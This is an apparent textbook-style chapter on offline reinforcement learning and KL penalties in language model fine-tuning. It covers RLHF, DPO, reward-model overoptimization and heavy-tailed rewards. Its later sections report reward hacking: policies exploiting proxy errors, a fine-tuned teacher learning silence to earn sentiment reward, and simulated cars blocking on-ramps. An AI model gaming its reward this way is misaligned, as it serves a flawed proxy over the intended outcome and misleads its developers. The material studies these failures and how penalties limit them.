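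IQL, a cloned flow policy, a one-step method and an actor-critic with an imitation term all failed to solve the four tasks. None had any success with the eight cubes, and in several cases the success rate leveled off far below 100%. Networks with 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train, improved results on some tasks but did not solve them.

Park and colleagues traced part of the failure to the number of Bellman updates between the end of a task and its beginning. Their test problem is a combination lock with a row of up to 4,096 states. Each state has one correct action, which moves the learner forward, and one wrong action, which sends it back to the start. The data covered both actions in every state, so there were no unseen actions. They compared ordinary Q-learning with a version whose target adds up 64 logged rewards before it uses the critic.

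Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but the ordinary version's values were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the goal. If every update added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total over 4,096 steps would be about 41 for one-step updates and 0.64 for 64-step updates. Larger networks and lower learning rates barely reduced the gap. Bootstrapping can therefore make a critic inaccurate even when the log has no missing actions.

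On the OGBench tasks, value targets that spanned more steps often improved both the final score and the benefit of more data. On other tasks, it helped to split the policy into one part that chooses an intermediate state and another that moves toward it. SHARSA, a method proposed in the same study, uses this split. A flow model trained by behavioral cloning proposes several states some steps ahead, a critic picks the best of them, and a second cloned policy moves toward it. The critic estimates the value of the logged behavior over blocks of steps, as SARSA does over single steps. SHARSA and a variant with a second round of selection were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks. Still, no method reached 100% on all of them, and SHARSA sometimes got worse with more data.

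Longer targets also have a drawback, because they reflect whatever the logged policy did in the meantime. In the earlier example, a three-step target from state y averages over A and B, so the learner ends the episode there, as the one-step method did, even though continuing and choosing B is worth more. More data from the same behavior policy would not change this. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that training on segments of fixed length can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even in simple deterministic problems with unlimited data. The right segment length therefore also depends on how good the logged behavior is.

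### When an offline policy starts learning online

Letting the policy collect some data of its own should fix many of these problems, but performance often drops when training switches from offline to online. For example, TD3+BC may have learned to choose B while its critic's estimate for C is still 5. If the online algorithm removes the imitation term, the policy moves to C and receives −10 until the critic's estimate is corrected. CQL's drop, which Kim and Oh measured, comes instead from its penalty having pushed values too low. Keeping the penalty after the switch avoids part of the drop but slows learning.

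Cal-QL limits how far the values fall. SMAC (score-matched actor-critic), a 2026 method, instead makes the critic and the policy agree before online learning starts. It uses a property of SAC, the algorithm often used for the online phase. At SAC's optimum, the policy's probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is a temperature that controls randomness, so the slope of the policy's log-probability with respect to the action equals the slope of Q divided by T.

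A policy and critic trained offline may not satisfy this condition. Suppose the policy is a normal distribution with a mean of two units and a standard deviation of 0.2. At 2.2 units, the slope of its log-probability is −0.2/0.04 = −5, while the straight-line critic has a slope of +1. SAC with T = 1 would start by moving the policy toward larger doses. SMAC adds a term to the offline training that pushes the critic's slope toward the one the policy implies, so that the first online updates change the policy little. The term does not test whether the two-unit dose is good, which still has to be judged from the logged data.

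### Uses outside simulators

In medicine, learned treatment rules are usually tested on patient records. The OVISS study (*JAMA*, 2025) used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for when to start a second blood-pressure drug, vasopressin, in patients with septic shock. The researchers tested the rule on records from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. They used off-policy evaluation and also compared deaths, after statistical adjustment, between patients whose doctors had happened to act as the rule recommends and other patients. The results favored the rule, but no doctor had used it to treat a patient. If patients who got the drug early differed from the others in ways that nobody recorded, the adjustment would not correct for that.

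A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that holds a hot plasma with magnetic fields. Experiments on one are expensive and last only seconds, but the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego has years of records. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble of 25 models on about 18,000 past experiments. They used it to compare policies that control how fast the plasma rotates at each distance from its center. The policies set the power and torque of particle beams, as well as a gas supply and microwave heating.

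In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion*, Bao, Sonker and colleagues (2026) turned a similar setup into a public benchmark called RL4F, with tasks for rotation, density, temperature and pressure. They replayed the recorded control signals in a learned model of DIII-D, trained the algorithms on the simulated results, and tested every policy in the same model. The table gives the average rotation error from both papers (lower is better). Only the order within a column is comparable, because the test conditions differ.

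| Method | Sonker and colleagues | Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 36.5 | 17.8 |
| CQL | 80.8 | 13.6 |
| EDAC | 32.1 | 13.3 |
| MOPO | 84.6 | 8.7 |
| MOBILE | 33.0 | 26.9 |
| RAMBO | 40.1 | 8.0 |
| PPO in a learned model | 29.5 | 9.4 |

RAMBO trains the policy against a model altered to be unfavorable to it. MOPO is near the top in one column and at the bottom of the other, and MOBILE shows nearly the opposite pattern. Sonker and colleagues trained on real measurements and tested on three closely related experiments, while Bao and colleagues tested on 300. Bao and colleagues' model-based methods also had an easier modeling problem, because they used the same type of network that had generated their data. That may be one reason they did best on most tasks. MOPO had the lowest error on temperature and pressure, and COMBO on density.

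Bao and colleagues did not run these policies on the machine, but Sonker and colleagues ran one of theirs. They chose PPO because it had the lowest error in the ensemble, although it had also trained there, which gave it an advantage over methods that learned only from the log. PPO had no explicit uncertainty penalty. Instead, each training episode used a different model from the ensemble, and the researchers added noise to the measurements because the tokamak's real-time estimates of the plasma are less accurate than the reconstructions available after an experiment. The researchers describe the results on DIII-D as promising, and the run shows that a policy trained only on records can control the real plasma. Ranking the algorithms on the machine would require running the others too.

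Robots allow repeated trials, so the tests are stronger. In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence described a method called RECAP. It trains a value function on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by human operators, and labels each logged action as better or worse than expected. The robot model then learns to imitate all the actions with their labels, and at run time the user asks for actions labeled better. This resembles return conditioning, but the label compares an action's outcome with what was expected from its state, so an easy starting position does not make an action look good. The company tested the policies on physical robots that made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes, and reported that the full method more than doubled throughput on some of the hardest tasks. The full method includes rounds of new data from the robot, so the gain does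 not measure what training on the original log alone could have achieved.

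## Kullback–Leibler penalties in language model fine-tuning

A language model can exploit errors in a learned score much as a robot's policy exploits errors in a critic. People cannot judge every response the model produces during training, so developers collect a limited set of judgments about which responses people like, train a network to predict them, and train the language model to give responses that the network rates highly. To keep the language model from drifting toward responses that the network misjudges, they usually penalize its KL divergence from the model they started with, as BRAC does for a robot's policy.

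### A learned reward in place of a critic

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes three stages of training. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good responses. Second, they sample responses from this model, ask people which of two is better, and fit a reward model to the answers. Third, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reference model in the Kullback–Leibler penalty is usually the model from the first stage.

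The reward model gives a score r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. A common way to connect scores to judgments is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

1 / (1 + exp( r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁) ))

A response that scores one point more than another should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three points more should win 95%.

Let A, B and C now be three complete responses to a prompt. The reference model gives A with a probability of 0.5, B with 0.499 and C with 0.001. Their true quality is 1, 2 and −10, as before, and the reward model scores them 1, 2 and 5. If labelers see four samples for each prompt, C appears in the samples for only about 0.4% of such prompts, so the reward model probably extrapolated its score of 5 from other responses.

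Training favors responses that the reward model scores too high, just as maximizing a critic favors actions that the critic scores too high, because the highest of many scores is often an overestimate. The number of possible responses is also very large. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10¹¹³ responses of 24 tokens.

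The errors do not usually compound, however. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the policy writes new summaries throughout training, and the reward model scores each one when it is complete. The score for C can raise the estimated value of the opening words that lead to it, but because the discount factor is 1, an error of 15 stays at 15. The training algorithm, PPO, also uses a second network to predict the final score of an unfinished summary, and that network may learn partly from its own estimates. New samples correct its mistakes, as they do for an online learner's critic, but they do not correct the reward model, which stays fixed while the policy trains.

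### The penalized objective and its optimum

For each prompt x, the policy π maximizes

average r(x, y) with y from π − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

where π_ref is the reference model. In this literature, β is the weight of the penalty and not the behavior policy. With β = 0, the best policy always gives C.

The optimum has a simple formula. Define a policy π* by

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

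where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β · ln(π*/π_ref) + β · ln Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

β · ln Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so the best policy is π*. Implicit Q-learning's weighted imitation has the same form, with the behavior policy as the reference, the advantage as the reward and k in place of 1/β.

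The table shows the optimum in the example for several penalty weights.

| β | A | B | C | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 37.6% | 61.9% | 0.6% | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 26.2% | 71.0% | 2.9% | 1.82 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 7.0% | 51.4% | 41.6% | 3.18 | −3.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 4.99 | −9.96 |

The average score rises as β falls, but true quality is highest at β = 2. At β = 1, the policy is already slightly worse than the reference model, even though it gives the best response much more often.

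The penalty on a response is β · ln(π/π_ref), in the same units as the score, so it rises as the response becomes more common. At β = 1, C is 28.6 times as common as it was under the reference model, so its penalty is 3.35 and its net score is 1.65. B has a penalty of 0.35, and A, which has become less common, has a penalty of −0.65. Both also have a net score of 1.65, so shifting probability from one response to another cannot improve the policy's objective.

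Because the probability of C cannot exceed 1, the penalty on C cannot exceed β · ln 1000, or about 6.9β. At β = 1, this maximum is larger than the 3 points by which C outscores B. At β = 0.25, it is only 1.7, so C is worth producing even if the policy always produces it. The penalty would be infinite only if the reference model gave C zero probability, and a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability.

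The penalty depends on how rare a response is under the reference model, which is only a proxy for how reliable the reward model's score is. A rare response that labelers have judged correctly many times is penalized as much as C. The penalty on a response that the reference model gives 30% of the time can never exceed about 1.2β, however much the reward model overrates it.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

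Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of C against B are 1 to 499. At β = 1, the 3-point difference in score multiplies these odds by e³, or about 20, giving odds of 1 to 25. At β = 0.25, it multiplies them by e¹², or about 163,000, giving odds of 326 to 1 in favor of C.

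The Bayesian interpretation is clearest when the score is a log-probability. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the optimum is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

Korbak and colleagues use this to explain why a penalty is useful even with a perfect reward model. Without one, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, and they argue that developers would not want a model that always writes the same text, however good. They cite studies in which language models lost fluency and variety when trained only to maximize a reward, in tasks ranging from translation to code generation.

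The Bayesian view also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Developers could choose the reference model's distribution with all texts containing curse words removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. Such a filter excludes those texts entirely, whereas a high enough reward can outweigh the KL penalty. A filter that excluded C would leave A and B at about 50% each. But somebody has to know what to exclude, and in the example nobody knows that C is bad.

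Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Reward maximization without a divergence term makes the model degenerate, while generative distributional control, which minimizes a divergence from a target distribution and is not reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of the KL-penalized objective. This is reasonable evidence that the divergence term preserves variety, but we learn little from it about errors in the reward model, which Korbak and colleagues take as given. In the formula, the mistaken 5 for C counts as evidence just as much as the correct 2 for B. They also acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

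The exact result assumes an explicit KL penalty and a policy that reaches the optimum. Some developers instead stop training when the KL divergence reaches a threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the result holds in that case, though it regards such formal results as only suggestive of what happens in practice.

### From melodies to summaries

The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller maximizes its reward minus its divergence from a default policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to a network that had learned to write melodies from 30,000 songs but often got stuck repeating a note. They froze one copy of the network as the reference and trained another copy with rewards for following rules of music theory. The share of notes in excessively repeated passages fell from 63% to almost zero, and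 listeners rated the new melodies as significantly more pleasing. A copy trained on the rules alone ended up choosing notes to which the frozen network gave an average probability of about 0.026, roughly the same as choosing at random among the 38 options.

A second experiment with the same method was less successful. The network wrote molecules as strings of characters and was rewarded for valid molecules and for several properties useful in drugs. It could score well by writing the molecule "N" repeatedly or by writing long chains of carbon, so the researchers added hand-written penalties for both. The final network still favored simple molecules with a lot of carbon, partly because carbon is very common under the reference model and the KL penalty therefore hardly discourages it. One measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417.

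Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues brought the penalty to offline reinforcement learning in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They trained a critic by bootstrapping on 14,232 logged exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots, with each of 20,000 words as a possible action. The rewards included one for asking questions and others for signs of a good conversation, such as laughter and positive words from the user.

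Plain Q-learning produced a chatbot that asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With a KL penalty toward a pretrained language model, the chatbot wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. Ninety people rated the chatbots on five seven-point scales, and the best penalized version scored a total of 14.7, versus 11.9 for plain Q-learning. The penalized chatbots got more positive reactions from users than the pretrained model did, but not better quality ratings. Jaques and colleagues suspect that their rewards did not cover everything that makes a conversation good. This KL-control method bootstraps, so its errors can compound, and its values later diverged on the Atari benchmark.

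*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) replaced the hand-written rewards with a reward model trained on human comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a happy or a vividly descriptive style. Each training label was a person's choice of the best of four continuations. With 5,000 labels, people preferred the fine-tuned model's text to the original model's for 88% of passages in the happy style and 86% in the descriptive one. Ziegler and colleagues added the KL penalty to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid and to preserve variety. The penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic, qualities the labelers were not asked to judge.

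Stiennon and colleagues used the same penalty to train models to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only from examples. In 2025, Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, still described the penalty as a common addition to this kind of training.

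### Estimating and setting the penalty

Summing a KL divergence over 10¹¹³ responses is infeasible, so developers estimate it from samples. For each response sampled from the policy, they compute ln(π/π_ref) and subtract β times that value from the score. Averaged over many responses, the subtracted amount is an unbiased estimate of the penalty, though it can be negative for a single response, as for A at β = 1.

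The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so the penalty can also apply token by token. Jaques and colleagues split each token's share into ln π_ref, which rewards tokens that are likely under the reference model, and −ln π, which rewards variety. They also tested a version without the −ln π term. In the example with β = 1, that version would always choose B, which has the highest sum of score and ln π_ref (1.30).

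Token-level penalties can also account for the reference model's certainty. Departing from the reference model may be less risky where it assigns similar probabilities to many next tokens than where it is nearly certain of one. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) multiplies each token's penalty by an estimate of this certainty, so that the policy can explore more where certainty is low. The paper reports that this method outperformed the standard penalty in its arithmetic experiments but does not solve the problem of a reference model that is confidently wrong.

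The weight β can be a fixed number. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, after scaling the reward model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's responses. At 0.03, the penalty for a response like C is at most 0.2 standard deviations. The penalty can be larger for longer texts. If the reference model gives a particular 75-token summary an average negative log-probability of one nat per token, the penalty for always writing that summary would be 2.25 standard deviations.

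Training runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β after each update:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the divergence is 15 nats and the target is 10, e is 0.2 and β rises by 2%, a rate at which it doubles in about 35 updates. The targets were 10 nats for the happy style and 6 for the descriptive one. A policy that always gives a response the reference model gives once in 22,000 tries has a divergence of 10 nats. In the three-response example, always giving C has a divergence of only 6.9 nats, so with a target of 10, this rule would keep lowering β and the policy would move to C.

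As with robots, the usual direction of the divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), discourages choices that are rare under the reference, which the opposite direction would hardly do. But it does little to prevent a loss of variety, since a policy that always gives B has a divergence of only 0.70. Generative distributional control uses the opposite direction, but measures the divergence to the policy from the target distribution π* instead of from the reference.

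Developers can also fine-tune a model, make the result the new reference and fine-tune again. If the reward model stays the same, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so n rounds at weight β have the same optimum as one round at β/n. With β = 1, the probability of C is 2.9% after one round, 41.6% after two, 93.9% after three and 99.7% after four, although each round counts as a small change by the usual measure, a fixed β. Some KL-control algorithms that predate Sequence Tutor measured the divergence from the previous version of the policy, which limits how fast the policy changes but not where it ends up. The step-by-step KL term in PPO has the same limitation.

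Collecting new judgments between rounds can correct the error. After one round at β = 1, four samples would include C for 11% of such prompts, compared with 0.4% before, and the labelers would reject it. Ziegler and colleagues compared a reward model trained only on the original model's responses with one they kept retraining on the policy's new responses. The two did equally well on the style tasks. For summaries, labelers preferred the policy trained with new judgments about two-thirds of the time, though results varied a lot between runs. Continuous labeling also made the software more complicated and label quality harder to check, so Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting judgments in batches. Stiennon and colleagues did so and kept the original supervised model as the reference.

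Miao and colleagues argue that limits on the model's output, such as KL penalties, restrict the search for better policies and often make the results worse. They propose instead penalizing changes in how much the network's internal signals shrink as they pass through its final layer.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train a language model on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the formula for π* in reverse. Since

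r(x, y) = β · ln( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · ln Z(x)

any policy π implies a reward, the one for which it would be the optimum. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the unknown Z(x) cancels. For a comparison in which people preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is

−ln σ( β · ln( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · ln( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). The language model learns to predict the judgments, with β times its log-ratio to the reference model as the score. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in this use of the reference model.

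Suppose people preferred B to A in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a difference of one point. At β = 1, the loss is lowest when B is 2.71 times as likely as A. The optimum of the penalized objective has the same ratio, 71.0% to 26.2%. At β = 0.25, both ratios are 54.5. A smaller β therefore allows a larger move away from the reference model for the same judgments.

If no comparison includes C, the DPO loss has no term for it, so the loss is the same for any probability of C as long as the ratio of B's probability to A's is right. If the policy is a table with a separate score for each response, training leaves C's score alone, and its probability stays near 0.1%. A neural network shares its weights among all responses, so training on A and B can raise or lower the probability of C. An explicit KL penalty would reflect such a change once the policy sampled C, but DPO takes no samples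 during training. On the other hand, DPO has no separate reward model that rates C at 5 and no search for high scores.

The penalty in DPO also depends on having mixed judgments. If every comparison favors B over A, no finite ratio minimizes the loss, so training keeps raising the ratio. It does so more and more slowly, much as conservative Q-learning lowers the value of an unseen action. Datasets often contain only one judgment for each pair of responses, so how far the policy moves depends partly on the length of training and on how the network generalizes from other prompts.

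The derivation also assumes that the reference model produced the responses. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute to imitate the preferred responses. In their tests on sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as existing methods, including PPO with a learned reward model.

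## Whether the penalty keeps a language model where its reward model is reliable

In the three-response example, the average score kept rising as β fell, even after true quality had begun to drop. With a real reward model, finding where true quality starts to fall requires a second judge that training does not optimize against.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Human labelers are too expensive to consult at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized language models against the proxies. They used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, in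 which the proxy chooses among n responses.

As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the reward model's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, PPO would do best at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats and return to its starting value at 55 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to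 n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Larger reward models and more labels reduced the damage, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to responses outside the reward model's training data. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that held for the answers in its training data, and then keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. Random noise in the proxy score cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score would be real, and true quality would never fall.

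They also varied the weight of the KL penalty. The gold score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached, so a penalized run followed the same curve as an unpenalized one but stopped sooner. At a given divergence, the penalized policy had a higher proxy score but no higher gold score. In this test, the penalty worked like early stopping. The researchers warn that the result may be sensitive to their settings, and PPO also has its own term that limits the size of each update.

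*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in methods like direct preference optimization (DPO), which can over-optimize even though they have no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score, with half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting the objective for length did not remove the over-optimization.

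*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on summarization, PPO with a KL penalty beat human-written summaries in 40.2% of comparisons, at a divergence of 9.2 nats. Without the penalty, it won 7.2%, at 192.6 nats. The penalty was clearly better than no constraint, but this comparison does not show whether stopping the unpenalized run at 9 nats would have done as well.

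### Rewards with heavy tails

A small KL divergence may not limit the damage if a few responses have enormous reward errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

Suppose a fraction 1/x³ of the reference model's responses score above x. A policy that gives responses scoring above 1,000 one time in a hundred, and otherwise matches the reference model, has an average score about 15 points higher than the reference model's and a KL divergence from it of 0.15 nats. A policy that gives responses scoring above a million one time in 100,000 gains the same 15 points at a divergence of 0.0003 nats. A limit on the divergence therefore doesn't limit the average score. It would if the fraction above x were e^(−x), because either policy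 would then gain about 10 points at a divergence of about 10 nats.

The second policy behaves exactly like the reference model 99,999 times in 100,000. If the enormous scores come from errors and true quality is not itself heavy-tailed, average quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that the reward can grow without limit as the divergence goes to zero, while quality ends up no higher than the reference model's. The closed-form optimum is also undefined, because its normalizing sum Z(x) is infinite for every β.

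If the reward model's scores are bounded or light-tailed, a policy cannot get arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model in KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the reward model's error and the true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the true quality of the policy that maximizes the penalized reward grows without limit as the penalty weight β shrinks to zero.

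One study tested two open reward models, built on language models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their scores for a chat model's responses looked roughly normally distributed. The larger reward model's scores for random token sequences fit this pattern less clearly. A search for high-scoring sequences found one so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence from the original language model by 13.35 nats and the average score by less than 0.03. This is fairly good evidence against heavy tails in those two reward models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

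But light tails do not make the penalty sufficient, because the independence condition still fails. In the three-response example, no score exceeds 5, yet training with a small β still ends with C, because C, the worst response, has the largest error. Kwa and colleagues think a similar dependence explains why gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' runs.

Clipping the reward is a simple way to handle heavy tails, but it creates errors if the true reward is also heavy-tailed. A stock-trading program trained on clipped profits would get the same reward for a ruinous loss as for a large one.

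### A reference model that leaves bad behavior possible

The reference model approximates the people who wrote its training text. If those people would never write C, a KL penalty toward them would be infinite for any policy that produces C, whereas the penalty toward the reference model is at most 6.9β.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a good predictor in an unfamiliar situation must leave some probability on behavior it has not seen, because a lack of examples is not enough to rule that behavior out. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability.

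Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns an idealized predictor, Solomonoff induction, which averages the predictions of all computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts human behavior well, another makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened, and predicts reward-maximizing behavior after it. Both fit the data equally well, so the data cannot change their relative weight. If the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight is about a millionth of the first's. The total penalty on a policy that behaves like the second program is then at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, however long the policy continues. More human data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and they prove that the complexity of the simplest one left grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

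To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they fine-tuned a policy to write a teacher's lines in a conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. They limited the policy's total KL divergence from the reference to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

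With a budget of 20 nats, the policy used much of it early on to establish a pattern in which neither teacher nor student said anything. An empty student reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. With 10 nats, the policy established this pattern only some of the time. GPT-3.5, as the judge, preferred the unmodified model as teacher over the 20-nat policy in 88.7% of comparisons and over the 10-nat policy in 84.7%.

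A divergence budget of 10 nats, which was also one of Ziegler and colleagues' targets, lets a policy always do what the reference model does in one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly answer a student with silence in even one conversation out of 22,000. If they are right, the policy was further from real teachers than from the reference model that imitates them. When they lengthened the conversations and kept the total budget the same, silence was at least as frequent, so a low divergence per token did not rule out this behavior.

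The theorem matters less if the limit on total divergence is too low to allow a switch to the bad behavior, or if a near-maximal reward is desirable. It also applies to a predictor that nobody can compute. The experiment supports the idea that a policy can switch to a simple behavior with little divergence, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not support the claim that reward-maximizing behavior is generally simple.

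Their proposed remedy resembles taking the minimum over an ensemble of critics. Instead of averaging the plausible models of the trusted people, the reference uses the lowest probability that any of them gives to each action. Suppose three models give A, B and C these probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 49.7% | 0.3% |
| Model 2 | 55% | 44.9% | 0.1% |
| Model 3 | 45% | 55% | 0% |
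| Lowest | 45% | 44.9% | 0% |

The penalty on C is now infinite. The lowest probabilities add up to only 89.9%, and the system asks a person for help the remaining 10.1% of the time. If one of the models is correct, the divergence from the trusted people is at most the divergence from this reference, so limiting the second also limits the first. But nobody has a practical version of this method for language models.

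### Small changes that lead to different states

Like BCQ's limit on each decision, a KL penalty on each action can still let a policy reach states very different from those the reference policy reaches. Suppose a reference policy chooses the smaller of two insulin doses half the time, and a new policy chooses it 60% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.02 per decision. But over 1,000 decisions, the new policy gives about 600 small doses, while the reference policy gives about 500 and rarely more than 550. The patient's blood sugar could reach levels that the reference policy never produces.

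Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalize differences between occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of its discounted visits that go to each state-action pair. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence also appears in conservative Q-learning's lower bound.

Let r be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward on the reference policy's visits, and let σ be the standard deviation of each reward there. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

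true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

In the three-response example, r is 0.66. For the KL-penalized policy with β = 2, the bound guarantees that true quality rises by at least 0.05, and it actually rises by 0.07. At β = 0.5, where C makes up 42% of responses, the bound is −6.1, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement, and true quality falls by 4.5.

The bound suggests subtracting λ · √χ² from the average proxy reward, with λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²), or 0.38 in the example. The policy that maximizes this penalized reward gives B 99% of the time and C 1%, for a true quality of 1.88. With a KL penalty, true quality never exceeds 1.56, whatever the weight. The chi-squared penalty grows in proportion to the probability ratio, while the KL penalty grows with its logarithm, so the chi-squared penalty can allow a large shift from A to B and still keep C rare. The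 chi-squared penalty also closes the heavy-tail loophole if the reward's variance is finite, because the average reward cannot rise by more than σ_proxy · √χ².

The weakness is in estimating r. A sample of a few hundred labeled responses would probably contain no example of C. Since the scores of A and B are exactly right, the estimate would then be r = 1 and the recommended penalty would be zero.

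Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy reward was average speed, and policies trained without a penalty raised it by having cars block highway on-ramps. The table gives each method's true reward at its best penalty weight (higher is better).

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | χ² on states and actions |
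|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as χ² on actions |

Penalizing occupancy instead of actions made a larger difference than replacing KL with chi-squared, especially for blood sugar, where penalties on actions did not improve on the reference policy. For the language model, the advantage of chi-squared over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

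The occupancy argument does not apply to a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because the whole response counts as one action and the policy has no influence on the prompt. The two kinds of penalty are then the same. They differ once a model holds a long conversation or uses tools. Occupancy then becomes harder to measure, and Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a second network trained to tell the two policies' visits apart.

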